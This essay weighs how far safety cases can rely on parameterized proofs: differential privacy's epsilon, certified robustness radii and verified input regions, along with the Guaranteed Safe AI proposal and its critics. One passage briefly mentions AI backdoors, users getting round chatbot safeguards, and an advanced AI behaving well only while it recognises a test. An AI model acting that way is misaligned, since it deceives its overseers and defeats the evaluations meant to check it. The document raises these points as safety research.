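# How much weight a safety case can put on parameterized mathematical guarantees

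## Safety cases and the three kinds of guarantee

Some evidence about the safety of a computer system consists of parameterized guarantees, which are proved statements whose practical strength depends on a number or region that someone chose. A statistician can prove that a published table reveals at most a certain amount about any one person. An engineer can prove that an image classifier returns the same label for every image within a certain distance of a given one, or that a controller's output stays within limits over a certain range of inputs. Such a proof can be correct even if nobody has shown that the chosen number or region suits the way people will use the system.

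Suppose a hospital wants to publish a model, trained on the records of 50,000 patients, that predicts which patients will be back within a month. The company that trained it supplies a correct proof that the training satisfies differential privacy, a standard that limits how far one patient's record can influence the result. The proof contains a parameter, epsilon, which the company set to 8. The hospital's privacy officer must decide whether to release the model. Even after a mathematician checks the proof, the officer may still not know why the company chose 8, or whether a patient with a diagnosis to hide has reason to worry. This hospital is invented, but its position is common enough that NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines for it in March 2025. The guidelines use the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database.

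### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Many other industries have long used safety cases to get from technical evidence to a decision to go ahead. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and safety cases have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. AI developers came to them recently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

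The hospital's safety case would start from a claim, perhaps that publishing the model will not let an employer or insurer learn a patient's diagnosis. The evidence would include the privacy proof, test results and records of who can access the raw data. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, and people tend to leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack without an argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

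Because a theorem looks finished, it is easy to leave out the argument that connects it to safety. We can infer "the patients are safe" from "the training satisfies differential privacy with epsilon 8" only if several other claims hold. The guarantee has to cover all of a patient's visits together, not just each visit separately. An epsilon of 8 has to be small enough. The danger has to lie in what someone can infer from the model, because the theorem doesn't cover risks such as a stolen laptop. The training program also has to do what the proof assumes. Each of these claims needs its own support.

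Feakins and colleagues add that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document only rubber-stamps a decision already made. A number that nobody can explain is easy to use in this way.

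### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) grew out of repeated failures to protect people by deleting their names. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) retells the best known of these failures. In the 1990s a Massachusetts state agency released health records of state employees without names or addresses but with sex, zip code and date of birth. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll of Cambridge for $20. Six people on it shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code. Sweeney could therefore pick out the governor's medical records, and she sent them to him.

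Publishing only averages does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, a company of 25 people announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person, and announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can then calculate that the new employee earns $630,000 (26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000). Each average is harmless alone, but together they reveal the salary because both are exact. This is why every DP method that gives useful answers adds randomness somewhere.

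The randomness in DP limits only how much difference it makes whether a person takes part. It cannot stop people from learning things from the data. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his data, so in their view it leaked nothing about him.

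The definition puts this as a comparison between two datasets, D and D′, that are alike except for one unit of data. Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, such as a table or a trained model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so no output can become much more or less likely because of one unit. Epsilon sets the size of the allowed change: a probability can grow by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 2,981 at the hospital's ε = 8. Delta is a small additive allowance on top of that factor. For a dataset of N people, practitioners usually keep it far below 1/N, because δ = 1/N would allow a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes their whole record. Each person's record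 is published with probability 1/N, so the procedure satisfies the definition even at ε = 0.

The inequality includes no assumptions about the attacker. As Fioretto and colleagues stress, the bound holds against someone with unlimited computing power, full knowledge of the procedure and any outside information, including databases that do not exist yet. Few other kinds of safety evidence cover such a wide range of attackers. The bound also does not depend on a particular method, since DP is a definition that many algorithms can meet, some with far more accurate results than others.

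#### The two-coin survey

The simplest of these algorithms, randomized response, is older than the definition. Warner proposed it in 1965 as a way to ask people about things they would rather not admit. In the usual modern version, the respondent flips a coin out of the interviewer's sight. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

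*Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) reproduces the textbook proof that this survey has ε = ln 3 and δ = 0. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4 (1/2 from tails plus 1/4 from two heads). Someone whose true answer is no says "yes" only after two heads, with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer "no". Since e^ε = 3, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Respondents can always attribute their answers to the coins, but the researcher can still estimate how common the trait is. If a share p of people have it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 350 "yes" answers from 1,000 people point to a true share of about 20%.

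In this case ε is easy to interpret, but it is harder to interpret in larger problems. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) shows this with a question that has 3,790 possible answers, the number of available emoji. This survey returns the true emoji with a probability e^ε times that of any particular wrong one. At ε = ln 3, it returns a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. To return the right one 75% of the time, as in the two-coin survey, it needs an ε of about 9.3. The theorem holds in both surveys, but the same ε can correspond to very different chances of exposure, depending on how many answers are possible.

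Numerical data needs a different kind of noise. For a query such as an average, the standard method adds random noise in proportion to the most one person could change the result, divided by ε. Fioretto and colleagues work through the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100, which one person can change by at most 0.01 years. At ε = 0.5 the published figure falls within about 0.06 years of the truth 95% of the time, and at ε = 1 within 0.03. The noise takes away almost no accuracy here because the group is large and the question simple. The two examples also differ in whom people have to trust. Survey respondents add the noise themselves, while whoever computes the average age holds the real ages and has to keep them safe.

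#### The privacy unit

Anyone applying the definition must decide what counts as "one unit of data". This privacy unit, which is what D and D′ differ in, can be a person, a record, a day of use or, as in Google's language model VaultGemma, a stretch of text. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, warns that protecting single entries may not be enough when one person contributes several.

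A theorem called group privacy shows why ε is insufficient without the privacy unit. If a procedure satisfies DP with parameter ε (and δ = 0) for one record, it satisfies it with kε for a group of k records. Suppose a hospital protects single visits at ε = 1, a respectable figure. For a patient with one visit, the data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. For a patient with a chronic illness and twenty visits, who may well have the most to hide, the bound is e^20, about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. For this reason, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), the draft of the NIST guidelines, treats two guarantees with identical ε and δ as not comparable if their privacy units differ.

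The word "differ" is a smaller source of ambiguity. Some authors compare datasets with and without a unit, while others replace one unit with another. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) reports that this choice changes ε by a factor of two. An officer therefore needs to know both the unit and the comparison to interpret "ε = 8".

#### Composition and post-processing

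Privacy losses add up. If one release satisfies DP with (ε₁, δ₁) and a second release from the same data satisfies it with (ε₂, δ₂), the two together satisfy it with (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). This property, called composition, holds even when an analyst picks the second question after seeing the first answer. The two-coin survey shows why losses accumulate. If an interviewer asks someone the same question ten times, with fresh coin flips each time, a person with the trait will say "yes" 7.5 times on average and a person without it 2.5 times, so the coins no longer hide much. The bound grows from 3 to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

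Composition lets a curator set a total privacy budget and divide it among many releases, which older anonymization techniques did not allow. It also means that the figure for one release does not cover the whole system. If the hospital retrains its model every month on the same patients at ε = 8, simple addition gives 96 for the year. More refined composition theorems often give smaller totals, but repeated releases add to the total under any accounting method.

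Post-processing the output, without going back to the original data, does not change ε or δ. An insurer can probe the hospital's model with any software, or combine it with a purchased database, and the guarantee remains as strong as on the day of release. The hospital therefore does not have to foresee the attack, but it must include every release when it adds up ε and δ.

### Local robustness and the certified radius

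The second kind of guarantee concerns inputs to a system already in use. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier return a different label. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the classic example, in which a classifier labels an altered image of a panda as a gibbon. Engineers trained classifiers to withstand known attacks, and other researchers then found new ones. Some researchers turned to proofs to end this cycle.

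Certification methods are designed to prove local robustness. A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, with radius r, if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most r. The certified radius is the radius for which this has been proved. The nearest input that F labels differently may be farther away, but if the method is sound, it cannot be closer.

Distance also needs a definition. A common choice is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for images whose pixels have 256 levels of brightness. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. The ℓ∞ norm, another choice, is the largest change to any single value.

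#### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues obtain their radii from noise. They take any classifier, make many copies of the input image, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each copy, and let the classifier label them all. The label that comes up most often is the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the top label has probability pA under the noise and the runner-up has probability pB, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within the radius

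r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the original classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Multiplying their difference, 2.56, by 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.64. An attacker could change 100 pixels by about 16 levels each and stay within that radius, so the label would still be "cat".

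The proof works by finding the worst case. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance t, all the noisy copies shift with it, and some cross a boundary into "dog". The classifier that loses most from the shift, among all those that label 90% of the original copies "cat", has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its "cat" share falls to Φ(1.28 − t/σ). With σ = 0.5 and t = 0.64, this is Φ(0), or one half. "Cat" keeps its majority for any smaller shift, and no other classifier does worse, so the result holds without any assumption about the underlying network and the method works on networks of any size.

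Smoothing is related to differential privacy. It first appeared under the name PixelDP, with radii derived from differential privacy inequalities by treating the pixels of an image like the people in a dataset. In both cases, noise makes two neighbouring inputs hard to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues replaced the PixelDP derivation with one that gives larger radii.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so smoothing estimates it by sampling. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for pA, then set pB to the remainder. Each certificate therefore holds only with high probability, in their case at least 99.9%. Among 10,000 such certificates, up to ten could be false on average. The user also has to choose σ. A larger σ makes larger radii possible but obscures the images, which lowers accuracy.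 On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

#### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation uses no sampling. It starts from a range for every input value and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit in the network can produce. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the label cannot change, and no probability of error remains. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the excess tends to grow with each layer. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and it may fail to certify an input that is robust. Mangal and colleagues report that complete methods, which always determine whether an input is robust, must solve an NP-complete problem and have trouble scaling to modern networks. Interval methods also restrict how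 engineers can build and train the network.

Neither technique establishes that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this their central complaint in *Position*, because a certificate gives a distance to the nearest input with a different label, and an image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too. A classifier that labels everything "cat" is robust at any radius. A safety case can therefore use a radius to support the claim that small changes will not alter the output, but it needs other evidence that the output was correct.

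### Verified input regions

The third kind of guarantee covers a verified input region, which is a set of inputs on which someone has proved that the network's output satisfies a stated property. An engineer chooses the region in advance, often as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. Local robustness is the special case in which the region is a ball around one input and the property is that every input in the ball gets the same label as the centre.

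An invented example is small enough to check by hand. A warehouse robot has a network that takes the distance d to an obstacle, in metres, and the robot's speed v, in metres per second. The network has two hidden units and one output, a braking score b:

h₁ = max(0, 2v − d)

h₂ = max(0, v + d − 2)

b = h₁ − ½h₂

The robot brakes when the score b is above 0.4. The engineers want a proof that it brakes at every distance from 1 to 2 metres and every speed from 2 to 3 metres per second. Interval arithmetic is enough to prove this. Over these ranges, h₁ lies between 2 and 5 and h₂ lies between 1 and 3, so b is at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is above the threshold. The proof covers all the infinitely many combinations of distance and speed in these ranges, which test driving could not do.

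The same example also shows that the method's bounds can be loose. The bound of 0.5 combines the lowest h₁, which requires a speed of 2, with the highest h₂, which requires a speed of 3. The robot cannot drive at both speeds at once, so the bound is below the true minimum in the box, which is 1. If the engineers had set the braking threshold at 0.8, the robot would still have braked everywhere in the box, but interval arithmetic could not have proved it.

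The proof does not cover inputs outside the box. For example, when the robot is 1 metre from the obstacle and moving at half a metre per second, both hidden units are zero, the score is zero, and the robot does not brake. Whether this matters depends on whether the robot ever approaches someone at that speed in the warehouse.

### Four questions for every guarantee

The hospital's ε, the classifier's radius and the robot's box come from different branches of mathematics, but anyone deciding whether to rely on them needs to find out the same four things.

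The officer needs to know who chose the parameter and why. *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Data Synthesis Methods* (2016) reports that Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of DP, called the choice of ε a social question in 2008 and suggested values from 0.01 to ln 3, or up to 3 in some cases. The hospital's ε of 8 is well above that range. The company may have chosen it only because the model stopped working at smaller values. Privacy can greatly reduce accuracy, and Cyffers cites an ImageNet accuracy of around 90% without privacy and 39.2% at ε = 8. Keeping the model useful would explain the company's choice, but the officer still needs a reason to think that an ε of 8 protects patients adequately.

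Some parameters are easier to translate into harm than others. In the two-coin survey it is easy, because a "yes" can at most triple the odds that a respondent has the trait. For a trained model, it takes many more steps to get from ε to the risk that someone's diagnosis is disclosed. Similarly, a radius of 0.64 measures pixel change and does not give an accident rate.

The threat model is the set of attackers, attacks and conditions that a guarantee covers, and harm can come from outside it. Near and Darais observe that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies a DP guarantee. Rotating an image, an example from Cullen and colleagues, is unlikely to keep it within the kind of distance that a radius measures. The slow robot is also outside the box that its guarantee covers.

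A safety case must also show that the proof describes the system that runs. The robot's proof covers three lines of arithmetic in which d is the true distance, but the robot in the warehouse relies on a sensor that may be dirty. A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a company certifies that classifier but deploys the original network without the noise to save computing time, the theorem is still valid but doesn't cover the deployed network. The hospital's officer has the same problem with the training code, which Near and Darais compare to cryptography because it is hard to get right.

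## The view that proofs should carry the main weight

Some researchers hold that proofs should carry most of the weight in a decision like the hospital's, because a proof covers every attack in a class, including those nobody has invented yet. The usual alternative is testing, which shows only how a system behaved under the attacks somebody tried. If the hospital hires a team to extract diagnoses from its model and the team fails, the officer learns only that this team's methods failed. A better method may appear next year, when copies of the model are already in circulation, and the bound at ε = 8, whatever its merits, will apply to that method too.

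### What tests leave open

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defend this view for AI systems in general. They argue that tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release. A model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret input sets off, and cryptography can make one extremely hard to find without knowing the input.

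Tests are also weak evidence about rare accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. That record gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance. The record also reflects only the road conditions during the test, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. An advanced AI system might even recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

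They cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This history supports theory in general more than proof in particular, since engineers also inspect bridges and test materials. *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary* (Somani, 2026) makes the argument more bluntly for business readers. Somani now asks which failures a team's design has made impossible, instead of how many tests the team ran.

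### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of dangerous AI systems to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. Guaranteed Safe AI is their name for a family of methods that could produce one from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

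The warehouse robot shows why supporters of this view want a world model. Its existing proof is about braking, but the people in the warehouse care about collisions. To prove anything about collisions, engineers would have to model how far the robot slides on a wet floor, how people walk around it and how often its sensor misjudges a distance. The specification might then require that the probability of hitting someone stay below one in a million per year. Such a theorem would give a probability of harm, which the hospital's officer lacks.

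Dalrymple and colleagues say that the acceptable level of risk should ideally be set by collective deliberation. The developer has to write down every assumption behind the guarantee, so a regulator or a member of the public can dispute any of them.

The guarantee's value depends on how well each component is made, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for all three. For world models, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified against the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Differential privacy is somewhat similar, since its bound holds whatever the attacker knows. The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee at level 0, through several kinds of automated testing, to a proof short enough for people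 to read at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough, and even level 8 requires the developer to know how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

An obvious objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They also explain how to lower a proof's guarantee to account for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If the robot takes ten steps a second and p is one in a million, the guarantee falls to 96.5% after an hour (36,000 steps) and to 75% after an eight-hour shift. The robot may be much safer than this, because the formula counts every error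 in the model as a failure. Still, even a flawless proof gives a weak bound over long periods unless the model is extremely accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping guarantees reliable by approving a system for a limited time and monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong. They also want a trustworthy backup that can take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

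### The research programme in 2026

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, put Dalrymple in charge of a programme to develop these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. Its aims have changed considerably since it began.

ARIA originally planned to show advanced AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service, but says rapid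 progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The money now goes mainly to software tools for proof and to cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as an encouraging precedent. Its formally verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

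That precedent concerns conventional software, whose intended behaviour engineers can write down in full. For neural networks that control physical systems, Ammann says a direct proof may be infeasible. The programme is therefore exploring certificates that a computer finds by training and then checks separately. The evidence for Guaranteed Safe AI in 2026 is much better for firewalls and operating systems than for robots among people. ARIA's change of direction has moved the programme towards the easier cases.

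Outside Britain, Idaho National Laboratory asked experts in August 2026 how formal methods could set guaranteed boundaries on AI in critical infrastructure (*Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions*, 2026). Many specialists see more promise in other work, however. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked research areas by importance multiplied by tractability, and six of the ten most promising approaches were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A low rank for theoretical work could mean that experts think it is too hard rather than unimportant.

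#### Cheaper proofs

AI progress has changed tractability more than any other part of the case. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues listed the highly specialised labour needed to verify even simple properties of software as one of their main difficulties. They hoped AI would take over much of it. By November 2025, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed skills soon without special funding. ARIA therefore cancelled a strand of research that would have trained models for the purpose and moved the strand's £18 million to the tools.

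Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate checker goes through every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code. It is also harder to game than a set of tests, since a program can pass the tests by handling only the cases they contain.

But checking a proof does not show whether the theorem is the one people needed. Ammann accepts this, writing that as proofs scale up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme now studies how people can audit those specifications and how to choose acceptable levels of risk in a way that the people affected would endorse. Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes a practical objection to relying on them, but it does not explain why the hospital's company chose 8.

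### Certified robustness as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues defend a much narrower theorem, the certified radius of a classifier. It concerns a norm-bounded attacker, who can change an input in any way that keeps the total change within a distance r. Critics find this attacker unrealistic because a real one has no reason to stay within r and may not be able to alter every pixel at will. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also say the practical impact of the research was unclear in 2023, when companies were willing to deploy vulnerable classifiers and few used certified ones.

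They answer that resisting this attacker is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. If a change that people cannot see alters the label, the classifier must be relying on features unrelated to the object in the picture. A certificate might ideally cover every picture that looks the same to a person, but Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can define that set formally. A second network could judge whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Proofs can at least handle distance, and researchers have adapted the same methods to rotations by limiting the rotation's parameters.

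#### Leaving the cycle of attack and defence

Before release, a developer can measure verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a sound method certifies the radius r. Mangal and colleagues prove that no norm-bounded attacker can push the expected accuracy below the true value of this share. If 7,000 of 10,000 test images meet both conditions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, implies with 95% confidence that accuracy under any such attack is at least about 68.8%. The theorem assumes that the attacker starts from images like those in the test set, that images with different true labels are at least 2r apart, and that a change within r never alters the true label.

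Testing with known attacks errs in the opposite direction. If the best attacks available today leave the classifier right on 80% of the images, a new attack may lower that figure but cannot raise it. Accuracy under the worst attack within r is therefore between the proved figure and 80%. Certification can end the cycle of attack and defence because no later attack within r can bring accuracy below the proved figure.

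#### Certifying each input, and abstaining

A developer can also run the check on every input after release, and have the system abstain or call a person whenever it cannot certify the radius r. If an attacker alters a photograph by at most r and the altered version passes the check, every image within r of the altered version gets the same label. That includes the original photograph, so the attack has not changed the label.

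This partly answers the complaint by Cullen and colleagues that an altered image can also have a certificate. Such a certificate is harmless if the attacker stayed within r and the classifier would have labelled the original correctly, but it gives no protection if either condition fails.

Abstaining also has drawbacks. Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check provides no guarantee, and that an attacker can provoke failures to make the system less useful. For example, an attacker who cannot make a car misread a road sign might still make it hand control back to the driver at every junction.

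The check must also be fast enough to run on every input. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for certifying networks that are already trained could take up to five minutes per input, even on a small network, and that smoothing requires too much sampling. They prefer to train the network from the start so that its scores cannot change quickly as the input changes. If the top label's score leads the next by Δ, and that lead can shrink by at most K per unit of distance from the input, the label cannot change within a radius of Δ/K. For example, a lead of 2 and a K of 4 give a radius of 0.5. Developers can calculate an upper bound on K before release, and each check then needs little more than a division.

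Mangal and colleagues show progress with results at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which would allow a single pixel to change by 36 brightness levels. In 2023 the method also excluded the standard attention layers that large language models depend on, because these have no finite K. The proof is also only as reliable as the program that does the checking, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes exploitable flaws in one published certifier of this type.

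### Differential privacy and its rivals

In privacy, the argument for proofs rests largely on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Cyffers accepts that people find ε hard to interpret but attributes the difficulty to privacy risk itself. Whether a disclosure does harm depends on who receives the information and on the terms under which the person first shared it. No single score can capture all of this, so the hospital would have to interpret any privacy score in context, whichever method produced it. Cyffers compares ε with accuracy, which researchers still measure even though most people cannot say how accurate a classifier needs to be for a given task.

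Cyffers thinks the rival measures only look easier to explain. One of them, k-anonymity, requires each record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. It can fail after just two releases. Suppose one release narrows a patient's diagnosis to asthma, HIV or diabetes, and a second, which groups the patients differently, narrows it to HIV, flu or anaemia. Anyone who knows the patient is in both can infer HIV. Differential privacy would also lose some protection after a second release, but composition limits the loss. Other measures are based on the attacks known today. They lack the post-processing property, so they cannot limit what a future attacker might extract from the same output.

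Cyffers therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. At present, privacy researchers have to break each new method before anyone doubts it, and even a successful attack may not discredit it. People continued to promote InstaHide, a scheme for disguising training images, after researchers had shown that they could reconstruct the originals. Cyffers would instead require anyone who claims to protect privacy without differential privacy to justify the claim explicitly.

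#### Small numbers from generous accounting

Cyffers is just as critical of researchers who treat a small ε as the goal, because they can often shrink it by changing what they count. The hospital's company could do this with label differential privacy, which protects only the answer a model learns to predict, in this case whether a patient came back within a month. The company could report a smaller ε, but the guarantee would not cover the diagnoses.

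A developer can also lower ε by changing who counts as trusted. Suppose n people train a shared model by sending noisy updates to a server. ε is much larger if the guarantee must hold against the server, which sees each person's messages, than if it must hold only against outsiders, who see the combined result. Cyffers puts the ratio at roughly √n, so with 10,000 participants and the same noise, a developer could report an ε of either 20 or 0.2. A developer can also get a small ε by pretraining on public data that includes some of the private data, then leaving pretraining out of the privacy calculation.

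For these reasons Cyffers would examine what a guarantee covers before arguing about the exact value of ε, and would treat ε as an order of magnitude. This is good advice for the hospital's officer, who should worry more about a guarantee with an ε of 1 that leaves out the diagnoses than about the difference between an ε of 7 and one of 8. But an argument against rival measures cannot show that the hospital should publish at all. Cyffers allows for this, noting that some tasks aim to learn exactly what people want to keep private, and that adding differential privacy to such a task is "privacy-washing".

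### Whether a proof alone could justify deployment

None of these authors claims that a proof alone could justify deployment. Mangal and colleagues call robustness a minimum requirement that a system can meet and still be unsafe. Cyffers wants people to read every privacy score in context, and Somani still calls testing necessary.

Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that tests alone are inadequate for dangerous systems and that their own approach may be necessary. But they also recommend a portfolio of methods with several layers of defence, and they allow that researchers might reach similar guarantees another way, such as by extracting an understandable program from a neural network. They build partly on a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", presents proofs as necessary but not as sufficient.

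Critics have sometimes overstated what the proposal promises. Martinez Suñe, now a researcher at ARIA, objected when one critic said its supporters were promising failure rates of zero, and pointed out that a safety specification can itself include a probability of harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies at greater length to objections by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

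A proof would be enough on its own only if its specification included everything that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues put such a specification at the top of their scale, where it "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts".

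## The view that an unexplained parameter gives false assurance

Critics of parameterized guarantees mostly accept the theorems, but they worry that people who cannot interpret the number will base decisions on it. If the hospital's privacy officer reads "provably private, ε = 8" as "safe to publish", the proof has made the decision easier but no better. The hospital might even have been better off without the proof, because the officer would have known that the question was still open.

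### Hearing "guaranteed" as "secure"

Cullen and colleagues make this criticism of certified classifiers, and they partly blame the vocabulary. Phrases such as "certified defence" suggest that a model is secure. A company that believes this may not add other protections, which would leave it with no defence against attacks the certificate doesn't cover, such as a rotated image. Cullen and colleagues call this security theatre, meaning that people feel safer than they are.

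The radius does not help a buyer notice the mistake. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a radius of 2, which may be large enough to include every other image in one dataset and too small to include any in another. An airport buying a baggage scanner would need to know the distance, on the same scale, between a picture of a bag with a knife in it and a picture of the same bag without the knife, and the certificate does not include that distance.

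Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who sees one learns that no successful alteration lies within the radius, and can start searching outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues agree in principle with the objection that partial protection is better than none. But they expect security theatre to be the more likely result as long as people market certificates as definitive proof, because users will neglect other defences and developers will grow complacent. Another possible objection is that certificates are still research tools meant for technical readers. Cullen and colleagues answer that managers and customers will also rely on certificates as their use spreads, and may overestimate the protection if nobody explains its limits.

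Cullen and colleagues base these predictions about behaviour on how researchers describe certificates, not on cases of companies that dropped a defence. They ask for research on how the wording affects users, and point to differential privacy, where such research has begun.

### Large values of epsilon

One of the inventors of differential privacy has raised the same worry about it. In *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) warn that a poor implementation provides "privacy mostly in name". They explain why with a thought experiment about a world of humans and ghosts, who differ only in that ghosts have no records in any database. Both live, work and fall ill in exactly the same way. An adversary has fifty years to find out whether a certain 50-year-old is a human or a ghost. The adversary may know everything else about the target, enrol them in clinical trials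 and choose the other people in the databases.

If the total ε across all the databases is small, the adversary cannot tell whether they contain the target's records. Including those records makes almost no difference to what anyone can learn about the target, whatever the data and whichever algorithm processed them. People can therefore reason about all small values of ε in the same way.

If ε is large, the adversary may succeed, and this reasoning no longer works. The theorem is still true, but its meaning for a particular person depends on the details of the program. Dwork and colleagues write that small epsilons are all alike, while each large one "is large after its own fashion". They compare two programs that report on how many people in a database floss. One publishes everyone's name and flossing habits, the other only the exact total. Both have an infinite ε because neither adds noise,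 but the total reveals far less than the list of names.

They write that reasoning about what the guarantee means becomes unsound when ε is large. They don't claim that a large ε means no privacy, and the flossing total shows that such a release can still be fairly harmless. The hospital's officer can't tell from an ε of 8 whether the company ran a fairly harmless program or a more harmful one.

The value of ε determines how much privacy loss the theorem permits. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, by a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, considers an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion about someone. At ε = 7, the output could leave that attacker more than 99% sure. Jayaraman and Evans report in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* that developers often pick a large ε to keep a model useful, with little understanding of how it affects privacy.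 Cyffers, who defends differential privacy, accepts that the label can mislead, and cites Apple's first deployment, which advertised a budget of 1 but allowed 16 a day.

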